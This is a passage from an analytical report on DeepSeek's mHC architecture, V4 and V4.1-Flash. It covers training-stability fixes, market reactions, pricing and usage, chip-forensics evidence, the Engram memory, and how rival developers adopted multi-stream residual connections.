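| DROP | +6.9 | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| GSM8K | +7.1 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| HellaSwag | +1.0 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 88.0 |
| MATH | +4.0 | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| MMLU | +4.4 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| TriviaQA | +3.3 | 83.3 | 82.8 | 85.6 |

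V4-Flash scored lower than V3.2 on five of the seven benchmarks, though the gap on GSM8K was only 0.3, which DeepSeek counts as a tie. Even V4-Pro did no better than V3.2 on BBH, the benchmark where mHC had helped the small model most. These results don't mean that mHC failed, because V4-Flash is much smaller than V3.2 and scores near 90 leave little room for improvement. But nobody could detect mHC's effect or estimate its size from them.

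To reduce risk, DeepSeek kept many components in V4 that had done well in preliminary tests, and it concedes that this made the architecture "relatively complex". It plans to reduce later models to their most essential parts. V4's use of mHC therefore shows that DeepSeek trusted the method, but not that V4 would have been noticeably worse without it. V4-Flash may not use all of mHC, since *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that the model barely mixes its streams in layers 22 to 42.

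### Instability despite mHC

DeepSeek had designed mHC to keep training stable, but V4's loss still spiked repeatedly during training. Going back to an earlier copy of the model stopped the spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek traced them to outliers (extremely large values) in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the router seemed to make these outliers worse.

mHC could not have prevented this kind of failure on its own. It stops the connections between layers from amplifying a signal, but it does not limit what a layer produces. If an expert outputs an enormous number, mHC adds it to the streams, and the write weights can even double it on the way. DeepSeek needed two other fixes, one for the router and one for the experts.

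The first, Anticipatory Routing, uses parameters from some steps earlier to pick the experts for each batch, but processes the batch with the current parameters. Normally the same parameters determine both a token's vector and the experts that process it, so a bad update can disturb both at once, and the poor choice of experts can lead to another bad update.

Keeping two copies of the parameters in use would be slow, so DeepSeek loads each batch early, has the model choose experts for it then, and stores those choices until training reaches the batch. This still adds about 20% to training time while it is running, so DeepSeek switches it on only when the software detects a spike. The software then returns to a slightly earlier point in training, uses the older choices for a while, and goes back to normal. The added time over the whole run is negligible.

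The second fix limits the numbers inside the experts. Each expert uses the SwiGLU function, which multiplies two sets of intermediate values, a linear part and a gate. Multiplication makes outliers much larger. For example, if both values are 300, their product is 90,000. DeepSeek restricted the linear part to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so no product can exceed 100. It applied these limits throughout both models' training and found that they removed the outliers without making the models worse.

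DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either fix works. Feedback between the router and the experts plausibly explains the first, and the second clearly limits extreme values, but neither fact explains why the outliers arose. DeepSeek named training stability as a subject for further research.

V3, which used ordinary residual connections, never had to be rolled back to an earlier checkpoint during training, so V4 was less stable than its predecessor even with mHC. V4-Pro was also more than twice as large and had new attention and a new optimizer, so this is not evidence against mHC. With ordinary connections it might have had just as many spikes, and with unconstrained Hyper-Connections probably more. But the rollbacks weaken the January argument that mHC would save money by preventing failed runs and restarts, because DeepSeek still had to build a system to roll back and retry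 automatically for the first flagship known to use mHC.

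## Whether V4 disrupted the industry

V4 used mHC, as many had predicted. Bloomberg Intelligence's suggestion that the model might cause another upheaval is harder to judge, because disruption could mean a market shock like the one in January 2025, a lead over rival models in ability, a steep fall in prices, or a shift in which models people use. V4 caused no market shock and did not take the lead in ability, but it was very cheap, and developers were using it heavily within weeks.

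### The market reaction in April

DeepSeek released V4 on a Friday. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, wrote that the biggest effects so far had been on the shares of other Chinese companies. SMIC, the chipmaker that produces Huawei's Ascend processors, rose 10% in Hong Kong. MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, the listed company behind Zhipu, both fell more than 9%. Oninvest's *DeepSeek has released a new "competitor to ChatGPT and Claude"*, citing Bloomberg, reports that SMIC rose 9.4%, Zhipu fell about 8% and Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, rose more than 13%.

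If those were the biggest moves, Nvidia's shares did not fall by anything close to the 17% they lost in January 2025. Gordon's article appeared less than two hours after trading opened in New York, but no delayed shock followed. On Monday, the South Korean and Taiwanese markets, which depend heavily on makers of AI chips and memory, reached record highs, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Herald.

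Investors had sold chip shares in 2025 because they thought a cheap model meant the world would need fewer chips, but in 2026 they bought Chinese chip shares, expecting a model adapted to Huawei's processors to increase demand for them. The companies that lost value were DeepSeek's direct competitors, and their losses were small compared with their earlier gains. Gordon put the shares of MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, which had listed in Hong Kong in January, at 370% and 700% above the offer price.

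### Were cheap Chinese models already priced in?

Reuters called the reaction to V4 "muted" and attributed it to what investors had learned since R1. In January 2025, DeepSeek was almost unknown, and R1 surprised investors who valued American technology firms very highly and expected a few of them to stay dominant. By April 2026, investors were used to efficient Chinese models. Lian Jye Su of Omdia told Reuters that V4 "followed a rather predictable path" and that share prices now reflected the expectation of new competitors. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of Ankura China Advisors said the "wow factor" was already priced in.

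Twelve weeks later, a release from another Chinese company tested this explanation. On 17 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it said rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Stock indexes in South Korea and Taiwan fell more than 6% on the news and Japan's markets fell 4%, according to CNN's *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). An index of semiconductor companies lost about 10% that week, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. A market analyst quoted in *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) said that K3 had cut estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's value by $314 billion.

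K3 was only one reason for the fall. Chip shares had already been volatile after months of large gains, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had dropped 4% the day before. But a reaction this large is hard to explain if investors had already fully accounted for cheap Chinese AI.

K3 came closer to the best models than V4-Pro did. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third among all models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas it placed V4-Pro among the leading open-weight models. K3 was also more expensive, so the bigger shock came from the more capable model rather than the cheaper one. Investors had probably priced in models like V4, which cost little and trailed the leaders by some months, but not one that nearly caught up.

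DeepSeek did move chip shares a little in September, when it released V4.1-Flash and said its models now needed less high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. Samsung fell 3.5% and SK Hynix 2.2%, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers' stocks with demand doubts* (Taipei Times, 2026). Investors were also worried about American interest rates, and most regarded the DeepSeek news as a short-term setback. Both falls were smaller than the daily moves of 5% or more that were still common for these shares.

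| Date | Model | Share moves |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Nvidia −17%, Nasdaq −3.1% |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 preview | SMIC +9.4% to +10%, Zhipu −8% to −9% |
| 17 July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | South Korea and Taiwan down more than 6%, Japan −4% |
| 11 September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Samsung −3.5%, SK Hynix −2.2% |

A larger fall came on 28 July, when Samsung and SK Hynix shares lost as much as 9.5%. The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026) again lists cheap models among the causes, along with China's progress in chipmaking and doubts about a $250 billion financing that Nvidia was considering for an OpenAI project. Because these causes coincided, nobody can say how much of the loss was due to any one model.

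### Did the papers spoil the surprise?

Su also told Reuters that companies and universities had widely explored new architectures and ways to save computation since R1. mHC was one of these advances. Readers of DeepSeek's papers and public code could have expected much of V4's design, including its connections between layers, some form of sparse attention and smaller cache entries. If this knowledge softened the reaction to V4, then publishing the papers slightly reduced the chance of the upheaval that commentators thought they signaled.

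The effect was probably small. DeepSeek had published V3's design and training cost a month before the January 2025 crash, and that didn't prevent it. The V4 papers and code also didn't show how good the model would be or what it would cost, which investors most wanted to know.

Press reports probably did more to remove the surprise. Between January and April they gave the model's name, its reported strength in coding, its support for Huawei's chips and a series of launch dates. K3, by contrast, was a surprise release. That fits with surprise mattering to markets, but K3 was also a stronger model than V4, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in market reaction was due to surprise.

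### V4's rank among its rivals

In its V4 report, DeepSeek estimated that it was about three to six months behind the best closed models. It based this estimate on standard reasoning tests. DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning effort, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on these tests but fell slightly short of their successors, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

V4-Pro led the open models in tests of general knowledge but trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro. It beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic benchmarks that use very long texts. In agent tasks, it matched two other Chinese open models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1, and was slightly worse than the best closed models.

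V4's agent results were well below what the leaks had suggested. In January, The Information's sources said V4 might outperform Claude and GPT models at coding. In DeepSeek's internal evaluation of agent work in April, V4-Pro did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6.

The delay made V4's position worse. If DeepSeek had released an equally good model in mid-February, as it reportedly planned, its lag in reasoning would have been roughly one to four months, about ten weeks shorter than it was. But nobody outside the company knows whether V4 was that good in February. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in the same week as V4, so DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5.4 was out of date almost immediately.

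Outside measurements were broadly consistent with DeepSeek's claims. According to Reuters, Artificial Analysis found that V4 was a large improvement over earlier DeepSeek models but had no clear lead over other open-weight ones. R1 had been in a stronger position because it had seemed to leap ahead of every other Chinese model. DeepSeek did not regain that lead in 2026. Moonshot followed K3 with Kimi K3.1-Pro in November, and it was the best open-weight model in AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's 3 December comparison of open and closed models.

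### Prices

V4 was far cheaper than the leading American models. At launch DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens of V4-Pro's output, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25, according to Gordon. V4-Flash cost $0.28. Moonshot's Kimi was already down to $4, so V4-Pro was only 13% cheaper than its closest Chinese rival. DeepSeek's prices were more striking because OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers had recently raised theirs or restricted use to cope with demand.

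DeepSeek said at launch that V4-Pro might become cheaper once Huawei produced more of its new Ascend 950 chips. By July, according to Chinese media reports summarised in now財經's *AI丨DeepSeek V4「滿血版」將發布*, DeepSeek planned to charge $0.87 for V4-Pro outside peak hours and $1.74 at peak, 75% and 50% below the launch price. The price of V4-Flash was to stay at $0.28 for most of the day and double at peak.

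A low price per token does not always mean a low price per task, because a weaker model may need more attempts. One developer quoted in the same article found that V4 took more rounds than Anthropic's Fable 5 to finish the same job. But in August, 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek 给大模型划出的「斩杀线」，斩的到底是什么* calculated that output from V4-Flash cost about 85 times less than output from Claude Opus 4.8, so V4-Flash could use dozens of times as many tokens and still be cheaper.

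Shen (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Flash hailed as 'Ferrari at bicycle prices'*, quotes a user who spent $0.31 on a day of long tasks with V4-Flash, after paying $35 for similar work with Kimi K3 and other similarly priced models. This is one person's account, published in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that was collecting praise for a Chinese product.

Price cuts by competitors would be the clearest evidence that V4 disrupted prices, but Anthropic did not cut its price. It charged $25 per million output tokens in April, and that was still the standard price of Opus 4.8 in August. Customers who wanted the strongest model were evidently still willing to pay for it, while V4 gave everyone else a much cheaper option.

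It is less certain that DeepSeek could afford these prices. On 6 August it told users that it would soon adjust prices across its whole API. In response, 钛媒体's *DeepSeek V4 Flash低价斩杀线背后* called low prices a double-edged sword and suggested that even Liang Wenfeng was struggling with the bill for computing power. DeepSeek doesn't publish what V4 costs to run, so outsiders can't tell how much of the low price came from an efficient design and how much from a thin margin or a subsidy.

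### Usage and funding

The strongest evidence that V4 disrupted the industry is how much developers used it. In mid-May DeepSeek became the largest provider by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies through one connection. By early June its share was close to 20%. DeepSeek stayed popular after V4's successor appeared. Reuters reported that an update of V4.1-Flash was OpenRouter's most-used model in the week after its release on 17 October. In November, versions of V4.1-Flash again led the rankings on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, an open-source coding tool.

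DeepSeek's models processed 14.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, before V4, more than any other open-weight family. V4 extended that lead and took DeepSeek past the closed models as well.

Token use had also grown greatly. In August OpenCode announced that the official version of V4-Flash had processed 8 trillion tokens on its platform, which 华尔街见闻 reported as a single day's total. OpenRouter averaged about 6.6 trillion a day across all of its more than 400 models. Much of this growth came from agents, which can work on one task for hours and so use far more tokens than a chatbot.

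Token counts overstate the financial importance of cheap models. Of the 8 trillion tokens, 5 trillion came from OpenCode's free allowance. If all 8 trillion had been output tokens billed at DeepSeek's ordinary price of $0.28 per million, the day's use would have cost about $2.2 million. The same number of output tokens from Opus 4.8 would have cost $200 million. The true figure for DeepSeek would be much lower, because agents mostly reread cached text, for which DeepSeek charged $0.0028 per million tokens. People use cheap models for work they would never pay for an expensive model to do, so much of this demand was probably new rather than taken from Anthropic or OpenAI.

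OpenRouter's figures also leave out everyone who buys directly from the company that makes a model or uses an app such as ChatGPT. Its customers can change models easily, which makes them unusually sensitive to price. A 20% share there shows that V4 was a serious choice for developers, but it is weak evidence of V4's share of the whole market.

Some large companies were dividing their work between expensive and cheap models. The delivery company DoorDash used Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for less demanding ones, according to InternetUA's summary. V4 and several other Chinese models contributed to this change in how businesses buy AI.

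DeepSeek's own valuation rose quickly. In April, when V4 came out, The Information and the Financial Times were reporting talks with Tencent and Alibaba that would value the company at $20 billion. In May DeepSeek raised $7 billion at a valuation of $52 billion, or $45 billion before the new money. That was more than twice the April figure, though the April figure came only from press reports about unfinished negotiations. In July DeepSeek began talks on another round at $70 billion before new money, which it completed in October. V4's reception may have helped, but the share prices of MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas show that investors were paying a great deal for Chinese AI companies in general.

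### The chips behind V4

People expected DeepSeek to disrupt the industry again partly because they believed clever design could make up for a shortage of chips. Gordon similarly argues that American export controls forced Chinese developers to train and run models with limited computing power, which taught them to be efficient and let them charge less. Gordon also writes that DeepSeek said it trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend processors.

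Evidence published in November points to Nvidia chips instead. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue examined the published weights of models from several Chinese companies and found traces of Nvidia's export-restricted Blackwell chips in both versions of V4.

The method relies on the random numbers that a developer assigns to a network's weights before training. A chip generates these numbers by a fixed rule from a starting number called a seed, and how it spreads them over the network depends partly on how many processor cores it has. Training changes the weights but leaves a faint trace of their initial values. DePue recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that could have produced them.

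V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, like Nvidia's B200 and B300, and V4-Pro matched one with 152, like the GB200 and GB300. All four are Blackwell chips. V3 matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800s that DeepSeek said it used.

A search this large will turn up some good matches by accident. DePue calculated that the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations above random variation). For the six Chinese models with Blackwell traces, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

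The case is strongest for V4-Flash, because DePue's team reproduced its match on physical Blackwell chips. For that model, the team also ruled out specially configured AMD chips, the only alternative it had identified. It considers AMD chips very unlikely for V4-Pro.

The traces show only which kind of chip created the initial weights. A developer could in principle create them on one machine and train the model on another, though there is little obvious reason to do so for a large model. DeepSeek therefore probably did most of the training on Blackwell chips, but the study doesn't prove it, and DeepSeek may have used Ascend chips for some of the work. The traces also can't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. Сизов (2026), in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, notes that they could have been in a data centre outside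 China, in which case DeepSeek may not have broken any export law.

Renting chips abroad was common. An investor quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) pointed out that the American rules controlled where a chip was shipped, not who used it, so a customer in Shenzhen could log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia. But The Information had reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were smuggled into China by intermediaries who first took the equipment apart overseas. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched". The forensic study supports the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips but does not settle whether they were smuggled.

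DePue estimated that training V4-Pro took about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips running for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000 chips. V4-Pro needed roughly three times V3's computation, but the estimate suggests that DeepSeek trained it on about as many chips, largely because each chip was faster. The estimate isn't independent evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, since DePue assumed their speed to calculate it. At the study's price of about $70,000 per chip, buying 2,000 to 2,500 of them would cost $140 million to $175 million, which isn't comparable with V3's $5.6 million rental cost.

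Architecture and chips therefore seem to have helped V4 in different ways. The compressed attention greatly reduced the computing power needed to process long texts, which helps explain the low prices, and adapting the model to Huawei's processors gave DeepSeek another source of chips for serving its users. But V4's design did not let DeepSeek train a flagship with less computing power than before, and mHC made training slightly slower. DeepSeek appears to have relied on some of the world's best chips for training.

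The chip shortage was also less complete than the popular account implied. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China despite the controls. Chinese companies still wanted more. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans when the US tightened its rules on chips and overseas data centres in November. The two companies would have had less to fear from the new rules if better architecture could easily replace the missing chips.

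## mHC and Engram after V4, up to V4.1-Flash

About two weeks after the mHC paper, DeepSeek published another architecture paper, again with Liang Wenfeng as the last author. It introduced Engram, a lookup memory that some forecasters expected to see in V4 alongside mHC. DeepSeek released V4 without Engram and first used it in a main model in September 2026, with V4.1-Flash. Engram is therefore a second test of whether DeepSeek's papers help predict its models.

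### How Engram works

Language models compute some things they could look up. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, give the example of "Diana, Princess of Wales", whom a model in an earlier experiment by other researchers needed about six layers to recognise. The first layers represented only Wales, the next a princess's title, and the sixth Diana herself. The meaning of such a phrase hardly ever changes, so a model that could look it up would have those layers free for harder work.

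Engram stores vectors in large tables and looks them up using the last two or three tokens of the text. It first merges tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple", which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. That still leaves nearly a quadrillion possible groups of three tokens, far too many for each to have its own row, so a fixed formula called a hash turns each group into a row number. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. To reduce the effect of this, Engram looks each group up in eight tables with different hashes, since two phrases that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the others.

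Engram retrieves the same vectors whatever the rest of the text is about, so they may not fit the context. The model compares them with what it has already computed about the text and calculates a gate between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 when the two don't match. It multiplies the retrieved information by the gate and adds the result to the residual streams. In a model with mHC, the four streams share the tables but each has its own gate.

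The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can work them out before the model runs. It can therefore keep the tables in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the fast memory on AI chips, and fetch the rows while earlier layers are running. Cheng and colleagues found that storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed the model by less than 3%.

The main test compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 routed experts per layer. The other had 55 and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for Engram. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token.

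| Benchmark | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

Engram helped most with reasoning and least with recalling facts, which is odd for a memory. The paper attributes this to lookups taking work off the early layers. Its measurements support this explanation, because what the Engram model had computed by layer 5 most resembled what the comparison model had computed by about layer 12.

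Tests by Alibaba's Qwen team have only partly confirmed Engram's benefit. In smaller experiments, Cheng and colleagues had found that loss was lowest when Engram received 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports a similar test, in which loss was also lowest with about a quarter of the parameters in lookup tables. However, replacing experts with tables did not clearly improve benchmark results. Adding tables while keeping the existing experts raised the average score from 45.4 to 47.9. The Qwen team then gave its model 51 billion parameters of lookup tables and described the result in August, before DeepSeek had used Engram in a main model of its own.

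### Four months for mHC, eight for Engram

The Engram paper's experimental set-up was a better guide to V4 than its main proposal. Unless they noted otherwise, Cheng and colleagues built their models on mHC with four streams, and they trained them mainly with Muon, whereas DeepSeek had trained the models in the mHC paper with AdamW. V4 has both mHC and Muon, but it lacks Engram. A careful reader could therefore see by mid-January that mHC had become a default in DeepSeek's research and that the company was trying a new optimizer.

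mHC reached a flagship in just under four months, and Engram took about eight. Little in the papers hinted at the difference. Nine people, including Liang, signed both, and DeepSeek tested both methods at 27 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens. Someone who knew how long mHC had taken and applied the same lag to Engram would have expected it in early May, four months too soon.

The most likely reason for the gap is the training schedule. DeepSeek was probably already training V4 with mHC when it published the two papers, and a large new set of tables is hard to add to a model partway through training. In its V4 report, DeepSeek listed sparse embedding modules, which include Engram, as future work. V4.1-Flash was the next main model it trained from scratch. If this is right, the lag depends mostly on when DeepSeek starts its next base model, which outsiders don't know. The eight-month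 gap is also within the 2024 range of three to eleven months, but that range is too wide to help much in predicting a release date.

### A new model under an old name

V4.1-Flash has a new architecture, although its name suggests an update of V4-Flash. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) highlighted Engram in its headline, *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*. It also reported that from 14 September DeepSeek would redirect all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, so the new model was the company's flagship in practice.

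DeepSeek adopted Engram with few changes. The tables sit in the second and fifteenth layers, as they did in the paper's 27-billion-parameter model, and hold about 27% of the inactive parameters, slightly above the range the paper found best. The model also looks up groups of four tokens. DeepSeek dropped a small filter that blended the results of neighbouring tokens, because its benefit did not justify the added complexity.

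Most of the other changes make the model cheaper for agents, which read far more text than they write. In an ordinary model, every input token passes through every layer, because each layer computes its own keys and values. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and the second 20 take their long-range keys and values from the output of the first 20, so most of the input can skip the second half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing.

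Layers also share their long-range cache entries. The first two layers attend only to nearby tokens. Of the other 38, four compute their own long-range entries and 34 reuse them. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. With 4-bit numbers, these take up 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. Each layer still keeps its own short cache of the latest 128 tokens.

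DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's base model is about as good as V4-Pro's at knowledge, reasoning and coding, with about a third of the parameters in its main network. It also reports no instability during training, whereas V4's loss spiked repeatedly. That is encouraging for mHC but doesn't show that mHC was responsible. V4.1-Flash has 21 fewer layers than V4-Pro and a different form of attention, and DeepSeek kept the limits on extreme values that it introduced for V4's experts.

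### Single-Pass mHC

V4.1-Flash keeps mHC's four streams and 20 rounds of normalisation but changes the order of the work to reduce memory traffic.

In V4, a chip runs three kernels one after another at each connection. The first mixes the streams and adds the previous layer's output. The second reads the new streams to calculate the connection's weights. The third reads the streams again and combines them into the next layer's input using the read weights. These kernels and a normalisation step move 20 vectors per token to or from memory. The minimum is 10, because the chip has to read four old streams and a layer's output, and write four new streams and the next layer's input.

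Merging kernels removes some of the memory traffic. The chip can start calculating weights from each piece of the new streams as soon as that piece is ready. But the read weights depend on the streams as a whole, so the chip has to fetch the streams again after calculating those weights. This version moves 14 vectors.

Single-Pass mHC avoids the second fetch by using the read weights from the previous connection. The formula becomes:

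Xₗ₊₁ = MₗXₗ + wₗF(rₗ₋₁Xₗ)

The new formula differs from the original only in the subscript of the read weights, r, which is l−1 instead of l. The chip already has these weights when the streams arrive, so it can do all the work in one pass and move only 10 vectors, 10 fewer than V4. Six of those savings come from merging kernels, which would also work with the original mHC, and four come from the new formula.

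DeepSeek found that using the older read weights made the model only negligibly worse. The saving applies when the model serves users. DeepSeek kept the separate kernels for the main training run, so the change did not reduce the extra training time that mHC requires. The halving also applies only to the data that the connections move, which is one part of the work of running the model.

### How V4-Flash uses its four streams

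In September, researchers at Huawei studied how a trained DeepSeek model uses mHC. For *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, they recorded the weights at all 86 connections in the July version of V4-Flash while it processed 512 passages of web text.

They measured how many streams each connection effectively uses. A connection that reads equally from all four scores 4, and one that reads from a single stream scores 1. Shares of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% give about 1.9. On average, V4-Flash read from 2.0 streams and wrote to 1.8.

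The network reads mainly from different streams at different depths. Two of the four streams dominate at 32 of the 44 connections in the first half, and the other two dominate at 36 of the 42 in the second half. Alimaskina and colleagues had found that small models with Hyper-Connections relied mainly on a single stream throughout, so V4-Flash makes better use of its streams than those results suggested. The streams also carry different information. They start out identical, but from the second layer onwards their average similarity is only about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

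The researchers then disabled parts of the mechanism without retraining the model. They measured perplexity on web text and the average score on six benchmarks, which was 84.22 for the unmodified model.

| Change | Perplexity | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest read path removed | +2.4% | −0.38 |
| Weakest write path removed | +2.7% | −0.05 |
| Two weakest read paths removed | +12.1% | −2.92 |
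| Two weakest write paths removed | +14.0% | −6.59 |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | +1.9% | +0.04 |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | +41.4% | – |
| No mixing in any layer | +42.3% | −3.28 |
| Fixed mixing in layers 0–21 | +0.2% | −0.25 |

Connections use about two streams on average, but two are not enough. Removing each token's weakest path barely affects the model's performance, while removing two paths per token makes it much worse. Most of the drop from removing two write paths came from school mathematics, where the score fell from 95.8 to 58.2.

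Mixing matters a great deal in the first half of the network but hardly at all in the second, where the matrices are close to the identity matrix and leave each stream almost unchanged. Even in the first half, the model does almost as well with one fixed matrix per connection as with a new one for each token. Much of mHC, including the 20 rounds of normalisation for every token, therefore adds little once V4-Flash is trained.

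In 2026, the Chinese outlet Synced (机器之心) asked in a headline whether mHC's streams had collapsed and stopped working (*DeepSeek mHC多流残差坍塌失效了？*). The study reached the milder conclusion that the model underuses its streams but still depends on them.

The study covers only one version of one model, with short passages and fairly easy benchmarks, and the researchers removed read and write paths only in separate tests. More importantly, they can't tell from the finished model what happened during training. The later layers may never have needed mixing, or the normalisation may have passed on too weak a signal for them to learn it. Mixing that looks useless in the finished model could also have helped earlier in training.

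Alibaba's experience is another reason for caution. The Qwen team tried restricting each layer of its own four-stream design to two streams. This barely affected the base model, but quality clearly fell after the later stages of training, so the team abandoned the idea.

### Cheaper and looser constraints

Other researchers tried to improve the mixing matrix itself. Yang and Gao's mHC-lite builds the matrix from every possible order of the streams, of which there are 24 with four streams and 40,320 with eight. KromHC avoids that growth by combining smaller doubly stochastic matrices. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) also replaced the approximate rounds with an exact method, and found small but consistent gains in an image model.

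These methods enforce the constraint better, but the constraint itself may limit how much the streams mix. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that the matrices in mHC, mHC-lite and KromHC all ended up close to the identity after training, so they barely mixed the streams, and suggested that this may be why the methods are stable. Its alternative limits how much the whole matrix can stretch a signal and drops the rule about rows and columns, which leaves more room for the streams to interact. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) keeps mHC's constraint but trains different streams for different objectives.

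### What rival developers adopted

By the end of August 2026, several other developers had described large models with four residual streams. They disagreed about whether the streams need a mixing matrix.

| Model | Developer | Mixing between streams |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu | mHC |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | mHC with smaller write weights |
| Hy4 preview | Tencent | None |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | None |

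According to Zhipu's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash* adopts mHC to improve scaling efficiency. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes the model's version of mHC as similar to V4's.

The South Korean company Motif Technologies had to modify mHC. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the method's write weights, which can double a layer's output, produced a growing number of extreme values over many layers. Motif therefore gradually lowered the weights' maximum from 2 to 1 during training. DeepSeek had traced similar extreme values in V4 to the experts and limited them there. Motif's experience suggests that the write weights can contribute to the problem, but the two models differ too much to be sure the cause was the same.

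Tencent released its Hy4 preview on 29 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*. It has 770 billion parameters, more than the main network of V4.1-Flash. On its *Hy4 Preview* page, Tencent calls the design "identity Hyper-Connections", meaning that the layers read from and write to four streams but nothing mixes the streams in between. On the model's discussion page, a user asked why Tencent had chosen differently from Zhipu (gl12b, in *关于你的deepseek mHC可能不需要"m"*). The reply, apparently from the developers, was that the two designs had shown about equal performance and stability at several sizes, so they chose the simpler one.

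Alibaba's Qwen team published the most detailed comparison. It trained models with 25 billion parameters on 560 billion tokens, varying only the residual connections. Its own design, Gated Residual, has no mixing matrix but weights every number in each stream separately when a layer reads it.

| Residual connections | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.617 | 50.9 |
| mHC with fixed weights | 1.596 | 52.5 |
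| mHC with weights recalculated for each token | 1.594 | 54.5 |
| Gated Residual | 1.590 | 54.7 |

This is good evidence that mHC works, because it comes from a competitor with no reason to favor DeepSeek. mHC scored 3.6 points higher than ordinary connections, close to the average gain of 4.5 points in DeepSeek's own largest test. But Gated Residual did just as well without mixing, and the Qwen team found that a mixing matrix added little once the model could read from its streams flexibly.

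The results from Tencent and Alibaba also help to interpret the Huawei study. Removing all mixing seriously damaged V4-Flash, but the model had come to depend on it during training. Models trained without mixing from the start seem to perform equally well. They also avoid the instability that mHC was meant to prevent, since streams that never mix can't amplify one another. The parallel streams, which rivals have all kept, came from ByteDance's Hyper-Connections. DeepSeek added the constraint on the mixing matrix, which has proved easier to do without.
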